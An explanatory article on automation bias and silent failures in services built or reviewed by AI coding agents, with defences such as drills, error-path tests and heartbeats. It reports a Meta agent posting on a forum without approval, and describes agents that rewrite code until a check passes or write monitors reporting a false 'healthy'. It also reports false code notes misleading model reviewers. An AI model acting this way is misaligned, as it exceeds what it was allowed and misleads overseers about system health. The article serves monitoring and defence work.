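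Amazon published a rebuttal saying that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far.

These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the engineer acted on the advice and the advice was wrong, the AI tool was one of the causes, even if a better safeguard would have contained the damage. Amazon could fairly argue that an engineer who read the old wiki page herself might have made the same mistake. But the page might have had signs of its age, such as a date or an outdated style of instructions, and these may be lost when an agent rewrites the advice in fresh, confident prose.

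A second account points to a larger role for AI. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, a forum post, quotes Business Insider's report on a 2 March incident in which shoppers saw wrong delivery times. An internal review reportedly named Amazon's AI tool Q as a primary contributor. Neither account makes clear whether this was also the incident with the wiki. NDTV, also citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two reviews for changes to 335 important systems. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers working with AI tools. The report and the denial could both be true if the two-review rule applied to every engineer, not just those working with AI tools.

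In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division had a smaller disruption involving its coding agent Kiro. According to Futurism, employees told the Financial Times that the agent had an operator's permissions and that no second approval was required. Amazon called the AI's involvement a coincidence and, according to GeekWire, attributed the disruption to an engineer's mistake in configuring access. If the employees' account is right, the agent's change went unchecked because the process didn't require a check, not necessarily because anyone trusted the agent too much.

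At Meta, an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on a company forum without approval. An employee acted on the inaccurate advice, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to see, according to the Verge article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The Information based its account on an internal incident report. Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled".

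None of these accounts documents overtrust. In both the Amazon and Meta cases, a person acted on wrong advice from an AI, but this was a commission error only if the person also had evidence against the advice. Neither company has published what the engineer knew, what they looked at before acting, or how reliable the tool had been until then. Readers therefore cannot tell an engineer who checked two sources and was unlucky from one who checked nothing.

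John Allspaw's *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with the phrase "user error". It draws on work by David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who described what often happens after opaque technology is introduced. People under pressure to meet higher expectations work around the new complications, which makes the system look as if it is running smoothly. When it fails, others look back and call the failure human error. Amazon's explanation fits that sequence, but it would also fit an ordinary slip by an engineer who had no workarounds.

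## Training and work practices that keep people able to detect failures

A company that puts an incident down to user error will often respond by warning its engineers to be careful or by giving them more practice. In the older experiments on automation, neither did much. Other practices did better, and each has a version that an engineering team could adopt:

| Practice | Version for an engineering team | Who took part in the closest experiments |
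|---|---|---|
| Training with real failures | Incident drill with a planted false diagnosis | Engineering students running a simulated life-support system |
| Temporary return to manual control | Shifts without the AI agent | Adults in a flight simulation |
| Judgement before advice | Written hypothesis before opening the agent's report | Veterinary radiologists and doctors |
| Inserted targets | Planted alerts among those the agent dismissed | Volunteers searching simulated luggage |
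| Accountability | An owner who can explain each alert | Students and airline pilots |

Nobody appears to have tested any of the five versions in the middle column with on-call engineers, so they are all inferences from other kinds of work.

### Why warnings and practice did little

In the flight simulation where students missed 41 per cent of the events that their aid failed to report, the researchers had warned them that the aid could fail. The students believed the warning and even underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that it reported 81 per cent of events, when it actually reported 94 per cent, according to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research. A general warning changes people's opinion of the aid, but they still have to decide from moment to moment whether to look at the gauges or keep steering.

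A second experiment in the same report compared three kinds of instruction, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. During the flights, the aid gave six wrong instructions. Students told they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of the six, and those told they must check it followed 3.31, a difference that could be chance. A third group, who learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, but this had no effect.

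None of this reduced omission errors, as Skitka and colleagues also reported in the published version. One possible reason is that a commission error begins with a message, which can remind people of the lesson, while an omission error comes with no such reminder. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the "Verify" prompt arrived at the right moment and still had no effect. Perhaps students stopped noticing the prompt because it came with every message and most messages were right.

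People who practice with automation that works largely learn to rely on it. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a two-hour flight simulation in which the software stopped correcting any faults for the last 20 minutes. During that time, people who had worked with software of constant reliability caught more faults than before, but still fewer than people whose software had varied in reliability.

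### Training in which the automation fails

A trainer can make the automation fail while people are learning to use it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* tested this in 2008 with engineering students and the simulated life-support system described earlier. The experimenter told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter then told them which faults they had detected.

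In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent (apparently 8 of 10) missed that fault, compared with 18 per cent (apparently 2 of 11) of those who had experienced failures in training. The groups were very small, but a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

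When the aid missed another fault a little later, 22 per cent of the warned group overlooked it, close to the 18 per cent in the trained group. Experiencing one real failure had apparently made the warned group better at detecting faults the aid missed, which the warning alone had not done.

For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The training had taught people to keep checking the system when the aid raised no alarm, but not to doubt its diagnoses. An earlier experiment at the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues also describe, had the opposite result. Its aid gave false diagnoses during training, and people then checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm.

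Seeing automation make a wrong diagnosis seems to make people less likely to accept the next one. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports an experiment in which 88 engineering students received a wrong diagnosis at the end of a session. Half had also received one at the start. Only 2 of those 44 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct ones until then. With just 11 errors in total, the evidence for a difference is borderline (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.05).

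Whether the aid had been right 5 times or 20 times before the final failure made no detectable difference. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure still checked more thoroughly two hours later, opening 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent among those who had not. No one has measured whether the effect lasts until the next quarter.

The drawback is extra checking when nothing is wrong. Bahner and colleagues' trained students opened about 19 readings a minute in quiet periods, while the others opened about 14. An engineer would have to take that time from other work. Trust may also stay too low. In Reichenbach and colleagues' longer sessions, students' trust dropped after the early failure and never reached the level of the group that had no early failure, even though the aid had been right 20 times since.

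### Two drills for the stock service

Because the effect is so specific, an engineering team would need at least two drills. In the first, the organiser disconnects a test copy of the stock service from its database, leaves the status page showing "healthy", and gives the engineer a complaint about a lamp. In the second, the alert arrives normally, but the organiser has edited the AI agent's report to blame a late warehouse file. The report links to a genuine log line about that file. The engineer can find the evidence against this explanation with one query, which shows that no stock figure has changed since 02:10.

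Like Reichenbach and colleagues, the organiser should then ask what the aid had proposed, which readings the person had opened, and how those readings compared. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. A record of their clicks would make those five look careful, so only their answers could show whether they had taken in what they saw.

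Suppose a two-hour drill for six engineers costs $1,200 in working time, and the agent gives 12 wrong diagnoses a year. If the drill reduces the share that engineers accept from 20 to 5 per cent, as in the experiment, it prevents an average of 1.8 wrong repairs a year. The drill pays for itself if a wrong repair costs more than about $667. This optimistically assumes that the effect lasts a year.

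The closest evidence from software is the coding experiment, in which programmers fixed nearly twice as many silent defects after feedback on their first round. This fits the older research fairly well. Neither experience with AI agents nor the initial warning that the automatic checks covered only the basics seems to have helped much. The feedback told programmers about particular failures, and it also helped with defects they had not seen before.

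Practice with the tasks could also explain the improvement, so the fit is imperfect. If Bahner and colleagues' result applies here, these programmers would have become better at checking an agent's functions but no quicker to notice that a health check had stopped testing anything.

### Taking the work back for a while

People can also regain attention by briefly doing the automated job themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants spent three 30-minute sessions steering, pumping fuel and supervising software that monitored engine gauges. For the first 40 minutes, they all caught few of the faults that the software missed. Some then watched the gauges without the software for ten minutes and handed the job back. In the remaining 40 minutes, they caught significantly more of the faults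 it missed. They improved both when everyone in a group took over at a fixed time and when only those who had been doing badly took over.

Switching between automated and manual control seems to do little harm to performance. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people switched every ten minutes, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance after the return to manual work. Each group had only six people, so the researchers could have missed a moderate loss.

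Deciding when to switch between manual and automated control may burden operators more than having the switches made for them. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues let some participants press a button that automated their steering for ten seconds. Others got the same pattern of switches but could not control it. Those with the button managed fuel less well and reported a heavier workload. This is a reason for on-call teams to schedule shifts without the agent on a fixed rota rather than leave the choice to a tired engineer.

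This practice is difficult to apply to software. Participants saw 16 faults in ten minutes of watching the gauges, so they learned how often things went wrong. If the stock service has one silent failure per 1,000 hours, an eight-hour shift without the status page has less than a 1 per cent chance of including one. The engineer would probably see no failures and finish the shift with the same impression the status page already gave, that nothing goes wrong.

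Shifts without the investigating agent are more promising, because ordinary incidents happen often enough to provide practice. These shifts may matter most where the agent also makes repairs, because Manzey and colleagues found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated of three aids, which carried out the repair itself.

Engineers who work shifts without the agent lose its help. In Skitka's simulation, students with the aid handled 89 per cent of events correctly, despite the errors it induced, while students without it handled 84 per cent correctly. The gap can be larger for experts. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study of 40 clinicians looking for torn knee ligaments in MRI scans. They were right 87.2 per cent of the time alone and 96.4 per cent with AI, so taking the AI away would have more than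 tripled their errors. A team could limit this loss by confining these shifts to minor incidents, or by letting the agent run as usual and hiding its report for the first 20 minutes.

### Writing down a judgement first

Hiding the agent's diagnosis at first gives the engineer time to form her own view. Before opening it, she writes one line saying what she thinks is wrong and what she would expect to see if she were mistaken. If she reads the diagnosis first, her search is likely to start from the agent's explanation, and her agreement is much weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

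Suppose the agent finds the right cause in 70 per cent of incidents and the engineer, working alone, in 60 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that, when both are wrong, they name the same wrong cause one time in five. They will then agree on the right cause in 42 per cent of incidents and on a wrong one in 2.4 per cent, so when they agree, they are right about 95 per cent of the time. If she instead reads the agent's report first and simply adopts its diagnosis in eight incidents out of ten, they are right only about 72 per cent of the time when they agree, barely better than the agent's 70 per cent on its own.

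In this example, the engineer and the agent also disagree in more than half of all incidents when they judge independently, and someone has to resolve each disagreement. The agent is right in about half of these cases, the engineer in a third, and neither in the rest. The engineer should therefore run a test that distinguishes between the two hypotheses rather than defend her own.

Fogliato and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording the finding took no extra time overall, but it seems to have made the radiologists more attached to their own answer, which helps only when that answer is better than the AI's.

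A newer trial by Everett and colleagues, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), found little difference between having the AI or the clinician give an opinion first. Seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases. Average accuracy was 85 per cent when the AI went first, 82 per cent when the clinician did, and 75 per cent with conventional resources. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant. However, writing a judgement first is supposed to help when the AI is wrong, and the AI was right about most of the cases, so average accuracy across all of them reveals little about that benefit.

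The timing of the extra effort matters too. In *Bias in the Loop*, the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, having to type in the right value after flagging an error discouraged people from making corrections. A form that requires an engineer to justify rejecting the agent's diagnosis would likewise make disagreeing more work than agreeing. If she writes a hypothesis beforehand, the effort is the same whether she ends up agreeing or not.

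A researcher writing in Tech Policy Press (*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*) found that people who used assistants that gave direct answers relied on them more over time, and then failed to notice even obvious errors. This is an association, so it does not show that forming a judgement first would have prevented the errors.

### Planting targets in live work

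Engineers can write a hypothesis only when there is an incident to explain. An engineer who reviews the alerts that an AI model has dismissed will find nearly all of them harmless, which makes it hard to keep looking carefully. Airport security screeners have the same problem, since almost no bags contain a weapon. Threat image projection software therefore occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees it, and the machine then tells her that it was artificial.

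People easily miss rare targets, even when they are trying to find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed rare targets mainly because they required more evidence before reporting one. Their ability to tell targets from other objects had not declined. Several attempts to correct the problem failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit carried over to periods when targets were rare. Because this practice leads people to require less evidence, they will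 also raise more false alarms.

Suppose the model dismisses 1,000 alerts a month, two of which were real faults. If the engineer's team plants 20 more realistic faults, the share of alerts that look like real faults rises from 0.2 to about 2 per cent, which is still very low. The team might match the laboratory remedy more closely by having her start a shift with ten minutes on a practice queue in which half the alerts are real past faults, with immediate feedback on each one.

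Planted alerts can also measure how well the review works. If she catches 14 of the 20, her catch rate is 70 per cent, though with so few alerts the true rate could be from about 46 to 88 per cent. After five months at the same rate, the range narrows to roughly 60 to 79 per cent. Planted alerts enter after the point where a silent failure would have disappeared, so the catch rate measures the reviewer's performance and not the monitoring's.

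Twenty planted alerts a month, at ten minutes each, take more than three hours. They can also do harm if an engineer changes the live service to fix a fault that doesn't exist, so the system has to reveal that an alert was planted as soon as someone responds to it. Engineers may also learn to assume that a strange alert is probably a test. No published trial among software engineers shows how large these risks are.

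### Making someone answerable

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to check it first. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would be accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and both groups made fewer automation-related errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from 52 students who identified targets in a simulated battle. Students whose decision aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their work.

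However, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held the professional pilots described earlier accountable, it made no significant difference, perhaps because pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft. In a study of AI-assisted hiring that BrainFacts describes, seeing ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score helped people, but reminding them that the final decision was theirs did not.

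Reminding people that they are responsible gives them nothing new to look at and no one to answer to, which may explain the hiring result. How people divide responsibility in their own minds between themselves and the aid may also matter. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been describing how they had already behaved.

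A promising way to create accountability for AI-written alerts is to give each one a named owner, who has to explain to a colleague which fault triggers it and which similar fault would not. The owner of the stock service's health check would have had to say that it reacts when the program crashes. The colleague would naturally have asked what happens if the database is unreachable, and that question would have exposed the gap without anyone reading the whole service. The explanation should include a case the owner has tried herself, so that she doesn't just repeat the agent's answer.

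At 15 minutes per alert, explaining 200 alerts every quarter takes 50 hours. If managers also used ownership to decide whom to blame, engineers would have good reason to avoid owning the difficult alerts, or to set thresholds so low that nobody could accuse them of missing anything.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls "automation bias". Those people must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system.

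High-risk systems include AI used to select job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure or the electricity supply. An agent that investigates an online shop's outages would normally not count as high-risk, but one that a European grid operator relied on to keep its network safe could. The duties will apply to high-risk uses like these from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028, after an amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

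Article 14 does not prescribe any particular training, so a provider could try to meet the awareness requirement with a manual page on omission and commission errors. In Skitka's study, however, students who had learned about both kinds of error still followed 43 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions.

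## Technical checks that expose silent failures

Engineers can also change the software so that detecting failures depends less on vigilance. The connection check that a coding agent wrote for the stock service swallows every exception and returns its last stored status, which is always "healthy". A rule in the build pipeline or a test of the error path could catch this flaw before release. After release, engineers have to rely on heartbeats, test transactions from outside and deliberately caused faults.

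### A build rule against swallowed exceptions

A build pipeline, the series of automatic steps that turns a code change into a release, can reject a change that breaks a rule. Yuan and colleagues built Aspirator, a scanner that applies such a rule to Java programs. It finds the handler for each instruction that can raise an exception and warns if the handler is empty, only writes a log line, or contains a note such as "TODO". The researchers estimated that fixing the bugs it finds would have prevented over 30 per cent of the catastrophic failures they studied.

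The same rule for Python would reject the connection check, whose handler contains only `pass`. It would accept this handler, which has the same effect:

```python
    except Exception:
        return last_status
```

An agent that rewrites its code until the warning disappears could easily produce this version. The stock service's `stock_level` function would probably pass as well. Aspirator does not flag an empty handler if the `try` block ends by returning a value and more code follows the handler, on the assumption that the later code deals with the error, but in `stock_level` that code returns an old figure.

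A stricter rule could reject every handler for the general `Exception` type unless it re-raises the exception. That would reject all three versions and accept the corrected check, which catches only timeouts and connection errors. But it would also accept a handler that catches only connection errors and then returns "healthy", because a rule about the form of the code can't establish whether a status is true.

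Strict rules need exemptions, such as for a main loop that has to survive any single error. Yuan and colleagues let programmers exempt particular exceptions and methods, and ignored missing files and errors during shutdown in their own scans. A team can require a written reason beside each exemption so reviewers see it. It can also start by blocking only new violations, since old code may contain hundreds. Parris's scanner runs from the command line and also looks for code that reports success after a failure, which is closer to the fault in the connection check. Such a scanner applies the same rules on every run, while the AI reviewer in his study passed most of what it flagged.

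### A test for each error path

An error-path test makes an operation fail and checks what the program reports. For the connection check, it could look like this, where `replies` and `times_out` are stand-ins for the database and `status` returns the word that the check reports:

```python
def test_lost_database():
    database.ping = replies
    assert status() == "healthy"
    database.ping = times_out
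    assert status() == "failed"
    database.ping = replies
    assert status() == "healthy"
```

The agent's check fails this test at the second `assert`. The order of events matters. If the stored status had started as "unknown", a test that only broke the connection and accepted any answer except "healthy" would pass, because the check would not yet have stored a success. In Yuan and colleagues' sample, 88 per cent of the failures that took several events to trigger depended on the order of those events.

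To enforce such tests, the pipeline can record which lines the tests execute and reject any change that adds a handler they never run. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from the handler and working backwards to a test that reaches it. In one of their cases, a rare exception occurred only if a server failed at a particular moment, and the handler then shut down a whole database cluster. A test can raise that exception directly. The researchers judged that unit tests, which each run one piece of a program on its own, could reproduce 77 per cent of the failures they studied.

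A stand-in fails only in the way its author expected. If the real `ping` ignored its timeout and waited forever, it would raise no exception and the check would never return, but the test, which uses the stand-in, would still pass.

### Heartbeats and the time of the last success

A check that never returns is a stopped monitor, which a heartbeat can detect. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* explains how to set one up for Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system:

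1. Write an alert rule that is always true, so that its alert fires continuously.
2. Have the alerting software send that alert to a service outside the company every few minutes.
3. Set the outside service to notify the team if the alert fails to arrive on time.

If the monitoring server crashes or the company loses its internet connection, the heartbeat messages stop and the outside service raises the alarm. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* lists wrong credentials and firewalls among the things to check. But the heartbeat may use a different route from ordinary pages, so it can keep arriving while pages go to a former employee's phone. PromLabs' *Meta-Monitoring Architecture* also recommends a separate pair of servers that only watch the main monitoring, because they are less likely to fail for the same reason as the main monitoring.

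This heartbeat does not detect a fault in the agent's connection check. The check keeps running and reporting "healthy", the alerting software works, and the always-firing alert arrives on time all night.

A better signal for this fault is the time of the last successful reply. Prometheus' *Instrumentation* advises programs to publish the time at which something happened and leave it to the monitoring system to calculate how long ago that was. A program that calculates the age itself can get stuck and go on publishing a small number. The alert rule for the stock service would be:

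```
time() - database_last_success_seconds > 180
```

Suppose the agent had recorded this time on the line after `ping`. When the database disappears at 02:10, the exception skips that line too, so the recorded time stops advancing. The rule becomes true at about 02:13, even though the function still returns "healthy".

If the service has never reached the database, there may be no recorded time for the rule to check, and therefore no alert. The Prometheus guide recommends publishing a default such as 0, which the rule would treat as a last success in 1970. If the whole service crashes, its metrics disappear, so the team also needs an alert for failed metrics collection.

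Some tools have the opposite problem and keep reporting old values. Prometheus' *When to use the Pushgateway* warns that the Pushgateway, which holds metrics for short-lived jobs, keeps publishing the last value it received until someone deletes it. A "healthy" status sent at 02:09 would still be published at 08:00 unless someone had deleted it.

### A test transaction from outside

Metrics from inside a service cover only the requests that reach it. If customers' browsers can't find an online shop's address, the shop's service receives no requests and records no errors. Google's *Practical Alerting from Time-Series Data* describes how the company addresses this with Prober, a program that sends requests as a user would and can check the content of the reply.

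Checking the page's content is essential here. Prefetch Technologies (2026) describes a general-purpose website check that accepts any success status code, and the stock service's health page would pass that check all night.

A program outside the shop could catch the false "healthy" by writing a new random stock figure for a test product into the database every minute, loading the product's page a few seconds later, and comparing the two numbers. The figure has to change each time because if the test product always had 500 in stock, the old figure saved before 02:10 would still be correct and the test would pass. With a changing figure, the test fails within about a minute of the firewall change. The program must also reach the database by a route that doesn't pass through the stock service.

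Google says a service aiming for 99.9 per cent availability probably does not need more than one or two probes a minute. Its engineers often probe both the public address and the servers behind it, which helps them locate a failure.

The test covers only the path it takes. If the shop keeps books in a different database, a successful test on a lamp doesn't show that requests for books work. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* warns that a complex service has far more types of request than anyone can imitate, and that successful test requests can hide real users' failures. If the only two customer requests in a quiet hour fail while 60 test requests succeed, the combined error rate is about 3 per cent, although the error rate for customers is 100 per cent. The team should therefore count test requests separately.

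### Causing the failure on purpose

Fault injection tests the whole chain from a failure to a person's phone. A team could adapt the procedure that Tao and colleagues used on agents' services to a test copy of the stock service:

1. Start the copy with its usual alerts and steady traffic, and wait until it has saved some stock figures.
2. Block its connection to the database with a firewall rule like the one that caused the original failure.
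3. Record whether the on-call phone rings, how long it takes and what the message contains.
4. Restore the connection and confirm that the alert clears.

The agent's check fails at the third step because it reports "healthy" and no call comes. The wait in the first step is important because a newly started copy has no saved figures. Without the wait, `stock_level` would crash visibly when it tried to return a saved figure, and the team could conclude that a lost database is easy to notice.

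A small test copy of the service is usually enough. Yuan and colleagues found that 98 per cent of the failures in their sample could occur on three machines or fewer. Starting a service was one of the events needed to trigger 58 per cent of the failures, and a configuration change was one for 23 per cent, so it makes sense to inject faults during releases and restarts as well as in steady running. The copy must send its alerts through the same route as the live service. Otherwise the test skips the final step of alert delivery and would miss an error such as a wrong phone number.

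The table compares the practices on four types of failure:

| Practice | Alerting has stopped | Check gives a false "healthy" | Shop shows an old stock figure | Pages go to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build rule | Misses | Catches an empty handler, misses one that returns the old status | Probably misses `stock_level` | Misses |
| Error-path test | Misses | Catches, if it requires "failed" | Catches, if it requires a warning with the figure | Misses |
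| Always-firing alert | Catches | Misses | Misses | Catches only if it uses the same route |
| Time of last success | Misses | Catches, if recorded only after a real reply | Catches a lost connection | Misses |
| Outside transaction | Catches only if it has its own alert route | Catches on the path it uses | Catches, if the test figure changes | Misses |
| Fault injection | Catches at the time of the test | Catches for the faults injected | Catches for the faults injected | Catches, if a person confirms the call |

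### How much thirty detected faults prove

A team can also use fault injection to estimate the share of faults its monitoring catches, which it can't learn from ordinary operation. Suppose the team injects *n* independent faults that are representative of real ones, and the monitoring detects them all. If the true detection rate is *d*, the chance of that result is *d*ⁿ. Setting *d*ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95 per cent lower confidence bound, *d* = 0.05^(1/*n*), because any lower rate would produce this result less than 5 per cent of the time.

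| Faults injected, all detected | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If the monitoring misses one of the 30, the bound falls to about 85 per cent. Even a 90 per cent detection rate makes the absence of an alert much more informative. In the earlier example, where 5 per cent of releases are faulty, a release without an alert has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being faulty if the monitoring catches 90 per cent of faults, and a 4.3 per cent chance if it catches 14 per cent.

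The bound depends heavily on the tests being independent. If 30 services all use the same connection check, disconnecting their databases one after another amounts to a single test. If the 30 faults are of three kinds, and the monitoring always either catches or misses a whole kind, the team has effectively run three tests and the bound is only 37 per cent.

Real faults may also differ from the injected ones. Engineers tend to inject faults that their tools make easy, such as killing a program, and they may have written the alerts with the same faults in mind. Suppose the monitoring catches every sudden disconnection but only a fifth of the faults in which a service returns wrong data. Injecting 30 disconnections would give a detection rate of 100 per cent, but if real faults are evenly split between the two types, the true rate is 60 per cent.

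Real failures also often occur only after an unusual history. Yuan and colleagues found that 77 per cent of the failures they studied required more than one event, and that 38 per cent occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. Two of the five systems came from the Hadoop project, whose developers already had a fault-injection tool, so the failures sampled from those two were probably ones the tool had missed. A team can make its sample of failures more realistic by recreating its own past incidents, though these exclude silent failures that nobody noticed.

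### Monitors that share the code's blind spots

When an AI agent writes both the code and its monitoring, the same misunderstanding can cause a fault and keep the monitor from catching it. Suppose the agent reads "keep selling if the database is slow" as permission to use old inventory figures indefinitely. It will write a handler that does so, and may then write a test that requires this behavior and an alert rule that doesn't flag it.

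If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of faults independently, only 1 per cent of faults will get past both. If the second misses half of the faults that the first misses, 5 per cent will get past both.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested how independent coding agents' mistakes are from one another. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program, and their versions often failed on the same inputs. Agents using a range of models wrote 48 versions, which the researchers ran on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

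Combining versions still helped a good deal. When three versions voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. If the versions had failed independently, the average would have fallen below one per million. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures.

Using different models makes failures somewhat more independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the average share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent. This was 44 per cent of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently, compared with less than 30 per cent when all the solutions came from one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors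 are more strongly correlated between models that come from the same developer or are more accurate. A team that picks the two best models available may therefore give up some independence.

Language models also make the same mistakes as each other on tasks other than code. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from different developers, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. These tasks differ from reviewing error handling, so the figures don't show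 how often two models would miss the same swallowed exception.

The legal result suggests that a team looking for defects would do better to investigate any reviewer's objection than to take a majority vote, because several models that share a mistake can outvote the one that is right. This approach does produce more false alarms. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers, but accepts that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. It recommends that a change go ahead only if several agents, possibly based on different models, all agree, so that any one of them can block it.

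Models vary widely in how well they review their own work. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updated old code and then judged whether their changes had preserved its behaviour. Of the 262 changes that had altered it, the models wrongly approved 83, or 31.7 per cent. Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while five others missed between 20 and 100 per cent. The model that introduced the most errors recognised all of them, so a model's skill at writing code is a poor guide to its skill at reviewing. A team can measure reviewing skill by planting swallowed exceptions in some changes and counting how many the reviewer reports. A second review by the same model may also help, since *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that only 52.2 per cent of the findings from two such reviews overlapped.

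False notes about the code can also mislead a reviewer. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models C and C++ functions to audit for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis tool. When notes falsely described a missing safety check as present, the models detected fewer real flaws, by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely described a check as missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Having the model verify each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second was smaller and not significant. An agent reviewing the stock service might similarly accept a comment such as "connection failures handled below". The team could remove such comments before the review, or ask the agent for the line that handles the failure.

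Changing the model does not fix an ambiguous specification, since every model receives the same one. Before seeing any code, a person can write a short list of the failures the service must report and the message each should produce. The outside transaction is independent in a different way. It compares two stock figures, so it will expose an outdated one regardless of any assumptions about the handler built into the agent's work.

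### What another alert costs

Each new alert can wake someone for nothing, and enough needless alerts will make people respond less to all of them. Google reports that people who get too many pages begin to skim or ignore them, including real ones. The team running Bigtable, one of its storage systems, once received so many emails and pages that it often missed problems that affected users. It temporarily relaxed its performance target, switched off the email alerts and used the time to fix the underlying faults. This is one team's recollection, without figures for how many alerts people ignored, but it agrees with the older research on false alarms. Liu and Gao also note that false alarms are a main reason developers ignore or abandon code scanners.

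A more sensitive alert can therefore lead engineers to fewer failures. Suppose one rule detects 95 per cent of faults but produces 43 false pages a month, and engineers properly investigate 60 per cent of its pages. They find 57 per cent of faults. If another rule detects only 80 per cent of faults but pages rarely, and engineers properly investigate 95 per cent of its pages, they find 76 per cent. The investigation rates here are invented, and a team would have to measure its own.

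Google chooses thresholds by starting from a reliability target. If 99.9 per cent of requests should succeed over 30 days, the remaining 0.1 per cent is the error budget, equivalent to 43 minutes of complete failure. A rule that pages whenever the error rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1 per cent could fire 144 times a day without the service missing its target. Google suggests these starting points instead:

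| Share of the 30-day budget used | Period | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | Page someone |
| 5% | 6 hours | Page someone |
| 10% | 3 days | Open a ticket for working hours |

Using 2 per cent of the budget in an hour means failing at 14.4 times the rate the target allows. Google also recommends requiring the same rate over the last five minutes, so that the alert stops soon after the fault does.

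The agent's handler in the stock service counts requests that use an old figure as successes, so the team has to change the code to count them as errors before it can tune the alert. With that change, the error rate would cross the one-hour threshold about 52 seconds after a total loss of the database.

Quiet periods need different treatment because, at ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9 per cent of the monthly error budget and would page someone immediately. At 02:10, the outside test transaction is a better source of alerts, since it runs every minute whether or not anyone is shopping.

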